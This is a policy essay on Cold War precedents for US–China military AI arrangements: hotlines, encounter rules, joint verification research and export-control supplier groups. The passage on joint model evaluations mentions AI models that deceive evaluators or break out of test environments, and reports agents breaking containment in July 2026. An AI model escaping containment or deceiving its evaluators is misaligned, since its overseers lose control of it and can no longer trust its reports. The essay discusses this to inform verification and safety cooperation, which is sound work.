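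In 2000 the two countries agreed on a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their warning systems around the clock. Quarrels over missile defence, funding, liability and tax kept it from opening. The 1988 agreement survived the same bad relations, which supports the conclusion of Alberque and colleagues that modest, clearly defined notices last better than broad and intrusive ones.

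Even simple notices don't always get to the people who need them. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the radar crews.

### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew quickly and began to challenge American fleets. Ships bumped each other and shone lights into each other's bridges, and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several low passes near the American carrier Essex, killing everyone on board. Fear that young, inexperienced officers might start a superpower showdown helped bring about talks, according to a book review in Khabarhub. Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes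 this speed to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

The 1972 agreement, as summarised by FAS, sets rules for how captains and pilots behave near the other navy. Ships must keep out of the other side's formations, and a ship following another must stay far enough away to avoid endangering it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Commanders use agreed signals to show what they are doing. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

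These rules don't limit how many ships a navy may have or where they may sail. They also need no inspectors, because the crew that suffers a violation sees it happen. Its navy can then complain through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and the two navies discuss complaints at a yearly meeting.

The review went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, all against the landing ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviet Union might call this a breach and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but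 refused the usual lavish hospitality, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that Soviet harassment had stopped after Americans raised it at these meetings, and that the United States had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The yearly meeting was probably important. The two countries signed a broader agreement on dangerous military activities in 1989, covering all their armed forces, but its review commission had met only twice when the European Leadership Network, a think tank, examined the agreement decades later.

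There is no reliable count of incidents before and after 1972. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that they fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, but the figure comes from a 2009 journal article, not from naval records. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down", but he was hardly neutral. The easing of superpower tension in the early 1970s would also have reduced incidents anyway. The October 1973 war is better evidence, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides and no serious incident followed.

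The agreement did not settle legal disputes over territory. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the agreement did not cover.

### Calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have plenty of hotlines. They agreed on a presidential line in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, added video in 2015, and set up further lines for space and cyber matters. Freeman and McFarland describe most of the cases below, and the 2009 case comes from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023).

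| Year | Crisis | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan island | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
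| 2020 | Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the US election | China's military took General Mark Milley's call, and he reassured his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach his counterpart |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister declined Austin's call |

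After the 2001 collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2023 China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The 2008 agreement gives each side 48 hours to answer an ordinary request for a call, although nothing prevents an immediate conversation.

Some of the delay comes from how China makes decisions. Officers can't speak for the government until its leaders have agreed on a position, and a junior official who talks to Americans without permission risks accusations of foreign influence. In 2024 the defence minister did not even sit on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

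Chinese leaders also refuse calls on purpose. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, who says China delays communication to show resolve and apply pressure. Others fear that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to operate closer to China, knowing they could use it to defuse an accident.

The exception in 2020 fits the idea that shared fear makes hotlines work. Chinese leaders thought an attack might be coming and wanted to hear that it wasn't. The Jamestown Foundation infers that when Beijing doesn't respond, it sees no immediate threat of escalation. That inference would be dangerous to rely on in a crisis, because leaders who were alarmed but still arguing among themselves would be just as silent.

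The worry about encouraging risk-taking also applies to AI. A navy that can explain away a malfunctioning drone might send out drones it has barely tested. Cold War governments responded to this worry by combining communication with rules of conduct, so that each had to restrain its captains as well as explain their mistakes.

Washington and Beijing copied some of those rules in non-binding agreements on air and sea encounters in 2014 and 2015, but China has refused to apply them in waters it claims. Pedrozo had argued against an agreement on the 1972 model partly because Chinese fishing boats and civilian agencies did most of the harassing, and a pact between navies would not bind them. Both governments also disliked being compared to Cold War enemies. A military AI agreement could have a similar gap if it covered the armed forces but not the contractors or companies whose systems they use.

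The channels are working better now. Global Times (2026) reported that American and Chinese officers met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and again in Shanghai later that month to review the encounter rules. The channels have not faced a crisis since these talks resumed.

### Promises of human control over military AI

Governments have made several political commitments about AI in their armed forces. All of them are non-binding.

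| Commitment | Parties | What it asks of them | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, launched by the United States in 2023 | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and a way to switch systems off | No. States report only what they choose |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Varies by summit | General principles on law, human responsibility and safety | No |
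| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | No, and there is no agreed text |

The Political Declaration is the most specific of these, and a conscientious defence ministry could use it as a checklist. It has little effect on relations between rivals because neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

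China joined about 60 governments, including the United States, in backing a brief call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. It declined to endorse the more detailed text at the Seoul summit in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The United States had changed presidents by then, so its withdrawal may have had little to do with the wording.

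Biden and Xi's 2024 statement had the advantage that both governments published it in matching terms, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Under the 2024 statement, a president could order a nuclear strike because an AI system had wrongly warned him of incoming missiles, and still comply.

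The Trump–Xi understanding is harder to pin down, because Bessent described it in more than one way in the same interview. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the swarm would break the first rule but not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds is barely involved in the decisions.

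Better wording would not make any of these promises verifiable, because outsiders cannot see what role software plays in a weapon. Computer logs might show whether a person approved a launch, but armed forces will not give a rival records of how they fight, and a government could alter the records before sharing them.

Rules for what AI-controlled vehicles do in public are much easier to check. A ship's crew can see whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance, shows agreed lights or signals, and stays away from a carrier that is launching aircraft. Most of the wording for such rules could come from the 1972 agreement. Accidents and disputes involving uncrewed craft are already possible. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them. These rules would not cover AI used in headquarters, but they could prevent some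 of the incidents most likely to start a fight.

### Choices in drafting a military AI line

Drafters have to plan for both quick communication at sea and slower communication between capitals. An uncrewed boat travelling at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a hotline between capitals can't prevent a collision. Only crews and drone operators using agreed signals could do that. The hotline would help afterwards, by letting one government explain what happened before the other retaliates.

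The next choice is who answers the hotline. Leaders have the authority to respond but may be slow to reach, while a duty officer is always available but may not be allowed to speak. Freeman and McFarland favour an idea from the researcher Christian Ruhl, a text line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without replying to it. This suits AI accidents because the government whose system has failed knows more than its rival and mainly needs its rival to read the message. An officer in Beijing could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng have worked on the civilian dialogue in which the two countries would warn each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A drafter would have to make sure that a warning about a drone passed from this dialogue to the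 armed forces, or have it sent directly through the defence link.

The message should contain facts that the receiver can confirm, as a missile notice does. A navy could say "This was an accident" whether or not it was true, but "We have ordered the boat to stop, and it will turn north by 14:20" gives the other navy something to watch for. If the boat has stopped responding to orders, its owner could give its position and explain how to disable it, though a navy would be reluctant to share that method.

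Each side also has to know that the message is genuine. Software can now imitate an official's voice or face, which makes telephone and video calls less reliable than they were in 2008. Encrypting text with keys that diplomats deliver in person, as in 1963, avoids most of this problem. The drafters could also require a person at each end to read the original message, in case an AI translation changes its meaning.

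Regular tests show that the equipment works, but they reveal little about whether anyone will use it in a crisis. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened. An unannounced drill with an invented AI accident, perhaps twice a year, would be a better test. The two sides could record how long someone with authority took to respond and compare the times at a yearly review.

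The hardest choice is how to keep the line open during a quarrel. China cut off defence contacts after Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and most did not resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The text could bar either side from suspending the line or postponing the review because of an unrelated dispute. Officials could then make the kind of argument that the Pentagon lawyer used in 1980, but the text could not force anyone to answer a call. Routine traffic might do more to keep the line open. If both navies sent weekly notices about tests of uncrewed craft, both would lose useful information by closing the line, and a warning about an accident would reach staff used to reading such messages. Russia's notice before the Oreshnik launch went through a system that had been handling missile notices for 36 years.

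## Organising joint research between rival states

Governments have no equivalent of missile-tracking radar for most AI work, so visible compliance scored 0 among the conditions for success. Joint research could raise that score, because scientists from rival states can build and test ways to verify compliance before either government has promised anything.

### Why rivals agree on science first

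Joint research commits governments to very little, because they give up no weapons and can call their scientists home at any time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that a government may also gain from helping its rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Rivals also share costs, as the United States, Russia and China do on ITER, a fusion reactor in France that was nine years behind schedule by 2024.

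Joint research can produce facts that both governments accept, contacts between people who later advise those governments, and verification methods that both have tried. The Cold War precedents varied widely in how much of each they produced.

### The Geophysical Year and Antarctica

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries made coordinated measurements of the earth, sea and sky. Twelve of those countries, including both superpowers, built more than 60 research stations in and around Antarctica. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty a year after the programme ended.

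The research clearly helped. Both superpowers now had stations on the continent, and neither had claimed territory there or recognised anyone else's claims. Te Ara's *Antarctica and New Zealand* describes how Washington used this position to call a conference. But the governments also had a dispute to settle, because seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. *This Day In History* reports that Argentine forces had fired on British troops in an area both countries claimed. In his invitation of May 1958, President Eisenhower warned of "political rivalries", according to Time.

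The same programme did not calm relations elsewhere. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, as a contribution to the Geophysical Year, and the United States responded by speeding up its missile programme. Scientific goodwill led to a treaty only where the superpowers had little military stake.

### The experts' conference of 1958

In the summer of 1958, governments sent scientists to Geneva for seven weeks to work out whether a control system could detect secret nuclear tests, and left the politics for later. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article published by the CIA, describes one Western team facing four Eastern delegations, so the meeting already looked like a negotiation.

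The experts agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each station would have had about 30 staff, for a total of more than 5,000 people. The experts also estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as a five-kiloton underground explosion and that inspectors would have to investigate them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Time called the system "nearly trickproof".

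The experts' evidence on underground tests came from a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. Within months, new tests in Nevada showed that such explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. By then the Soviet Union had adopted the experts' plan as its own, and for months it refused even to listen to the new evidence, Time reported. An American panel proposed better instruments that would recover some of the lost ability to detect tests without adding staffed stations. The panel also had only a small sample of tests to work from, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*.

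The conference led to test-ban talks, which opened ten weeks after it ended. But it turned a provisional estimate into a bargaining position, so an honest correction looked like a trick. Seismologists later found that the proposed network would have done more than American officials were asking for in 1963. Participants in a similar conference on AI could reduce the problem by stating in advance what new evidence would change their conclusions and when they would meet again to review them.

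### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and the 1988 experiment

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists could monitor the other country's nuclear test site. Personal contacts made this possible, especially with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy who advised Gorbachev. By July American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. They found that the hard rock there carried the vibrations of small explosions a long way, which made monitoring easier. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

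The two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment in 1988 to resolve a specific quarrel. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that the 1974 treaty set on underground tests. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the shaking it causes, with a formula such as:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The number *a* depends on the rock. If, for example, the rock in Kazakhstan raises the magnitude by 0.3 compared with Nevada, an analyst who uses the Nevada value of *a* will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 250.

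In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without having to look inside the weapon. In June 1990 the governments signed new verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December.

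The 1988 US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment is the best precedent for joint research on AI verification, since it produced a method that both sides had tried on real explosions. It also had advantages that an AI project would lack. The treaty to be verified already existed, a single number, the explosive yield, would settle the argument, and Reagan and Gorbachev were already reaching agreements on other weapons.

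### Apollo–Soyuz

In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and their crews shook hands. Engineers had spent three years designing a docking mechanism that worked for both craft. Very little followed politically, perhaps because the mission did not address anything that either government feared about the other. Another joint flight was planned but never flown, and in 1982 the United States let its space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they used a descendant of the 1975 mechanism.

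### What joint work can cost

The most obvious drawback is that know-how leaks. Bucknall and colleagues describe how joint ventures with American companies significantly boosted China's technology industry. But knowledge also flows the other way. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI everywhere.

Research can also become a substitute for limits. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to improve the checks on the 1974 treaty before discussing stricter limits on testing. Once the checks were ready, President George H. W. Bush's administration saw no need for further limits, and the United States stopped testing in 1992 only because Congress required it. A government that dislikes limits on AI could likewise say for years that its scientists are still studying how to verify them.

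Joint work is also easy to suspend. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences called off joint meetings with its Soviet counterpart after Moscow sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. In 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Cooperation on the International Space Station continued after Russia invaded Ukraine that year, but the station's American and Russian sections can't easily run without each other.

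The US–China science agreement shows that suspicion can shrink cooperation without ending it. The two countries signed it in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. One project under it, a study of about 250,000 Chinese women, showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and the governments renewed it that December. It now covers only basic research between government bodies, with new rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI, so a joint project on AI safety would need a separate agreement.

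### Which AI topics give a rival least

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation on a topic would advance the most capable AI systems, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The table lists some of their topics in rough order, starting with those that give a rival least.

| Topic | What a rival could gain | Their view of the area |
|---|---|---|
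| Shared definitions of incidents and standards for companies' safety plans | Very little, since both sides write down what they already know | Easier |
| Checking how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security, or a chance to hide a flaw in the checking tool | Easier |
| A shared computing centre for safety research | Computing power that it could use for other purposes | Harder |
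| Tests of dangerous abilities | Ways to get more out of a model, and secrets about weapons or computer networks | Harder |

These are reasoned judgements, since nobody has measured how much information leaked through past cooperation on AI safety. The study also leaves out the benefits of each topic by design. Shared definitions are safe to work on largely because they add little new knowledge, and governments may still try to shape them to favour their own companies. Verification is a better topic for joint research, because its risks are fairly low and the results could make a cap possible.

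### Working together on verification

Two rival governments might want to know whether a data centre can prove that it has not carried out a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for example by repeating some of the jobs on machines that both sides trust, and then assess whether the unexplained chip time is long enough to hide a violation.

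In a hypothetical example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified jobs account for 20.5 million of them, the remaining 1.1 million are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But five such centres working together would have 5.5 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the run. Scher and Thiergart list this kind of distributed training among the main difficulties of verification, because it may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

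Scientists could study how to detect hidden training runs without touching either country's best models. They might use a few hundred older chips and a model anyone can download. An American team would hide a training run in the records while a Chinese team searched for it with power meters and devices that intercept traffic between chips, and then the teams would swap roles. Both would learn how easily the method can be fooled while revealing very little about their frontier AI. Joint work also matters because neither government is likely to trust a meter the other built alone. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find faults in them, to make a backdoor harder to hide.

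Joint research on verification needs to start well before an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are the methods closest to ready, and that states could probably evade the technical methods until research improves them. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of development, but they are more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. One version could take less than two years to design and test.

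### Working together on model evaluations

Tests of dangerous abilities are much harder to share. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers have to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and that knowledge is dangerous. They also have to get the model to perform at its best, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival can also use a good test as a target when developing the ability it measures.

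If each side tested the other's models directly, the developer would worry about theft and the tester about being shown the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on some chips that run only code both sides have approved. These could hide the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined government.

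Some parts of testing are safe to share, such as ways to tell whether a model has already seen the questions in training, or tests for false and biased answers. Containment, which means keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, also looks like a good topic for joint research. China's latest AI safety framework mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. An American company would benefit if Chinese developers contained their agents better, though it would want to fix its own weaknesses before describing them.

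### What already exists

Governments and scientists have set up several forms of cooperation on AI safety since 2023.

| Effort | Does China take part? | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | An interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, which summarise the evidence without recommending policies |
| International network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024 | No | Joint tests, beginning with a pilot on an openly available Meta model |
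| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes | A panel of 40 experts, appointed in February 2026 over an American vote against, with a mandate for yearly reports |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Scientists from Chinese institutions did | An agreed list of research priorities on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Senior Chinese scientists do | Joint statements, including a 2024 call for limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval |
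| US–China exchange of testing practices | Yes | A stated plan |

Joint AI research involving Chinese scientists has produced documents, while joint tests have taken place without China. The documents are useful because they give officials in both countries a common account of the risks. But they resemble the 1958 Geneva report more than the 1988 experiment, because no country has yet had to let a rival measure anything.

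The planned US–China exchange could change this. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. The talks that began in September 2026 are part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a tariff dispute could easily interrupt them. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say which tests he meant. Officials will stay on the easier topics if they compare when companies test, who reviews the results and what would delay a release, but exchanging the tests themselves will raise all the problems of sharing evaluations.

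Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the dialogue to extend to technological cooperation. VOA also covered a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, where former American security official Chris McGuire said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. A small verification experiment might still be acceptable, since it would give neither side a better model. The scientists at the 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues asked governments to support such research. If relations worsened during the experiment, each country would keep the methods it had tested and could continue alone.

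## Forming an informal group of supplier states

A supplier group needs only the exporters to take part, unlike joint research, which needs the rival's scientists. It is useful when a dangerous project depends on goods that only a few countries make. If those countries agree on what to withhold, and from whom, a buyer they refuse cannot get the goods elsewhere.

### How exporters coordinate

The members agree on a list of goods and on the conditions for selling them. Each government applies both through its own export law, and its own officials decide on each licence. There is no treaty to ratify and very little administration. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member governments but no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers, the United States runs the information system and Germany hosts the website, according to the group's own description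 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

The main difficulty is commercial competition. If the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a machine to a suspicious buyer, a Japanese company may fill the order. The Dutch company then loses the money, the buyer still gets the machine, and Dutch officials will find it harder to refuse next time. The NSG and some other groups therefore have a no-undercut rule. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy organisation, a member that refuses a sale tells the others so that they can refuse it too. Since 1992 NSG members have promised not to approve a sale of dual-use goods (which have both nuclear and ordinary uses) that another member has refused without consulting that member first. They can still approve the sale afterwards, but they have to explain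 themselves to the other member beforehand.

### The five existing groups

All five groups are voluntary and decide by consensus, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from a Vienna research centre.

| Group | What prompted it | Goods on its lists | Members | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee, 1971 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricted nuclear exports without listing the equipment | Nuclear material and equipment | 39 | Both inside |
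| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | The same, plus dual-use goods | 48 | Both inside |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | Both outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 | Russia inside, China outside |
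| Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed 1995 | The end of the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 42 | Russia inside, China outside |

The NPT required exporters to sell certain equipment only under IAEA inspection, and the Zangger Committee began as a way to work out which equipment that meant. Its members decided that their conclusions would not be legally binding, and by August 1974 they had agreed on two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026).

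India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporters met in London, including France, which had not joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union. They published guidelines in 1978, and then the group was inactive for 13 years. During that time Iraq, an NPT member, bought ordinary industrial goods that were not on the group's list and used them to build equipment that was. The group added its dual-use list and the rule on refusals only in 1992, after Iraq's secret programme was discovered.

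The Australia Group started because several governments had restricted the ingredients of chemical weapons in different ways, and buyers went to whichever country had the loosest rules. The missile group's strictest rule is a strong presumption against selling any missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the weakest rules of the five. Members tell each other about their arms sales to non-members and about the dual-use goods they have sold or refused to sell them, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), but one member may approve a sale that another has refused and tell the rest afterwards.

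### Whether the controls slowed anyone

Supplier controls probably delayed some weapons programmes, but it is hard to say by how much. Robichaud, in Asterisk, argues that the controls introduced after India's 1974 nuclear test made building a bomb more expensive, slower and riskier. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries that might go nuclear, and only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired the bomb since India's test. But he thinks the main reason so few did is that most governments decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. He also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb, all of which strengthened in the same years as the controls.

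Robichaud cites two statistical studies, by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Matthew Kroenig, on the effects of supplying nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb. Kroenig found that countries receiving the most sensitive help, such as plants for making bomb fuel, were more likely to get it. If supplying technology spreads weapons, withholding it should slow their spread. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because governments already considering a bomb have more reason to ask for help.

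The physicist R. Scott Kemp makes the opposite case for the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. He argues that many countries could build a basic version without foreign help, so export controls can't be what stops them. Pakistan's experience partly supports him. American pressure led France to back out of selling it a plant for extracting plutonium in 1978, but Pakistan was already working on centrifuges. However, its engineers still needed designs that A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European companies. Gaps in the export control lists left many of those parts available.

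The record for missiles and chemicals is just as mixed. Argentina abandoned the Condor II, a missile project it had shared with Egypt and Iraq, and joined the missile group in 1993. American pressure and a new civilian government influenced this decision as much as the group's rules did. North Korea, which belongs to no supplier group, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and others throughout. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had made the gas from chemicals bought inside Japan, an Australia Group member, so export rules did not apply to the purchases.

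Export controls work best against countries with little industry of their own, and even then they mainly cause delay. China has a great deal of industry, so chip controls could slow it but are unlikely to affect it as much as earlier controls affected smaller countries.

### How the groups weaken

Consensus lets a single member stop a group from adapting. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked additions to the Wassenaar lists, and the other members can't easily expel it because it would not vote for its own expulsion, according to the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2024). Russia has also kept out Montenegro, which says it meets every condition for joining (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the blocking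 as the arrangement's example of non-compliance. That seems to blame Russia too much for a weakness in the rules, which allow any member to do this.

The other members have partly worked around Russia. In September 2025 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits and quantum technology to the EU's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the American think tank CSIS, traces a similar approach to September 2024, when Washington introduced controls that exempt exports to countries with equivalent rules. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms, found that proposals for replacement groups had gained little support, but that members had used Wassenaar meetings to discuss controls they later adopted separately.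 Members still updated the shared lists at their December 2025 meeting. A deadlocked group can be worth keeping as a place for officials to exchange information.

Powerful members can also bend the rules. In 1992 the NSG began requiring buyers without nuclear weapons status under the NPT to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. India had a military programme and did not qualify, but the United States wanted to trade with it, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India's inspected civilian plants. In return, India promised to continue its moratorium on testing, separate its civilian plants from its military ones and tighten its export controls. The deal put more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also gave the country whose test had led to the group's creation access to trade that other states had obtained by renouncing nuclear weapons. China has since blocked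 India's application to join. China itself joined in 2004 and went on to build more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that it had agreed to them before joining.

Excluded states resent rules they had no part in writing. The NSG acknowledges complaints that it tries to deprive others of nuclear technology, and answers that almost all its refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection. That is the suppliers' own account, but their rule is easier to defend because any country could qualify by accepting inspectors, and most did.

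### Designing a supplier group for AI

An AI group has to include every country that could supply the goods on its own. For the most advanced chips, the list is short. American companies design most of them, TSMC manufactures them mainly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and Japan makes other essential equipment. Including Taiwan would be difficult because most governments don't recognise it as a state. A possible solution is the NSG's practice of letting governments declare that they will follow its guidelines without joining.

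The items differ greatly in how well a licensing officer could control them.

| Item | Main suppliers | How controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | High. The machines are large, few and need regular servicing by the maker |
| Advanced chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Medium. Smugglers can move them, and chips already sold are hard to trace |
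| Cloud access | Any country with large data centres | Medium. Nothing crosses a border, so officials must rely on the operator to identify its customers |
| Model weights | United States, China | Low. A thief can copy a file, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published |

The definitions need frequent revision. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions with slower connections between chips to stay just inside the limits, and the United States tightened the rule a year later. The NSG's last full review of its lists took three years and produced 54 changes. An AI group that worked at that pace would be controlling obsolete chips. Controls on model weights have already proved politically difficult. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models,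 but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

Unlike nuclear exporters, AI exporters have no existing inspectorate to rely on. As a condition of sale, they could still ask a buyer to name the company that ultimately owns the chips, keep the chips at a declared site, let the seller check that they are there, and promise not to resell them without permission. A stricter condition would require the data centre to keep a register of its large training runs, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe.

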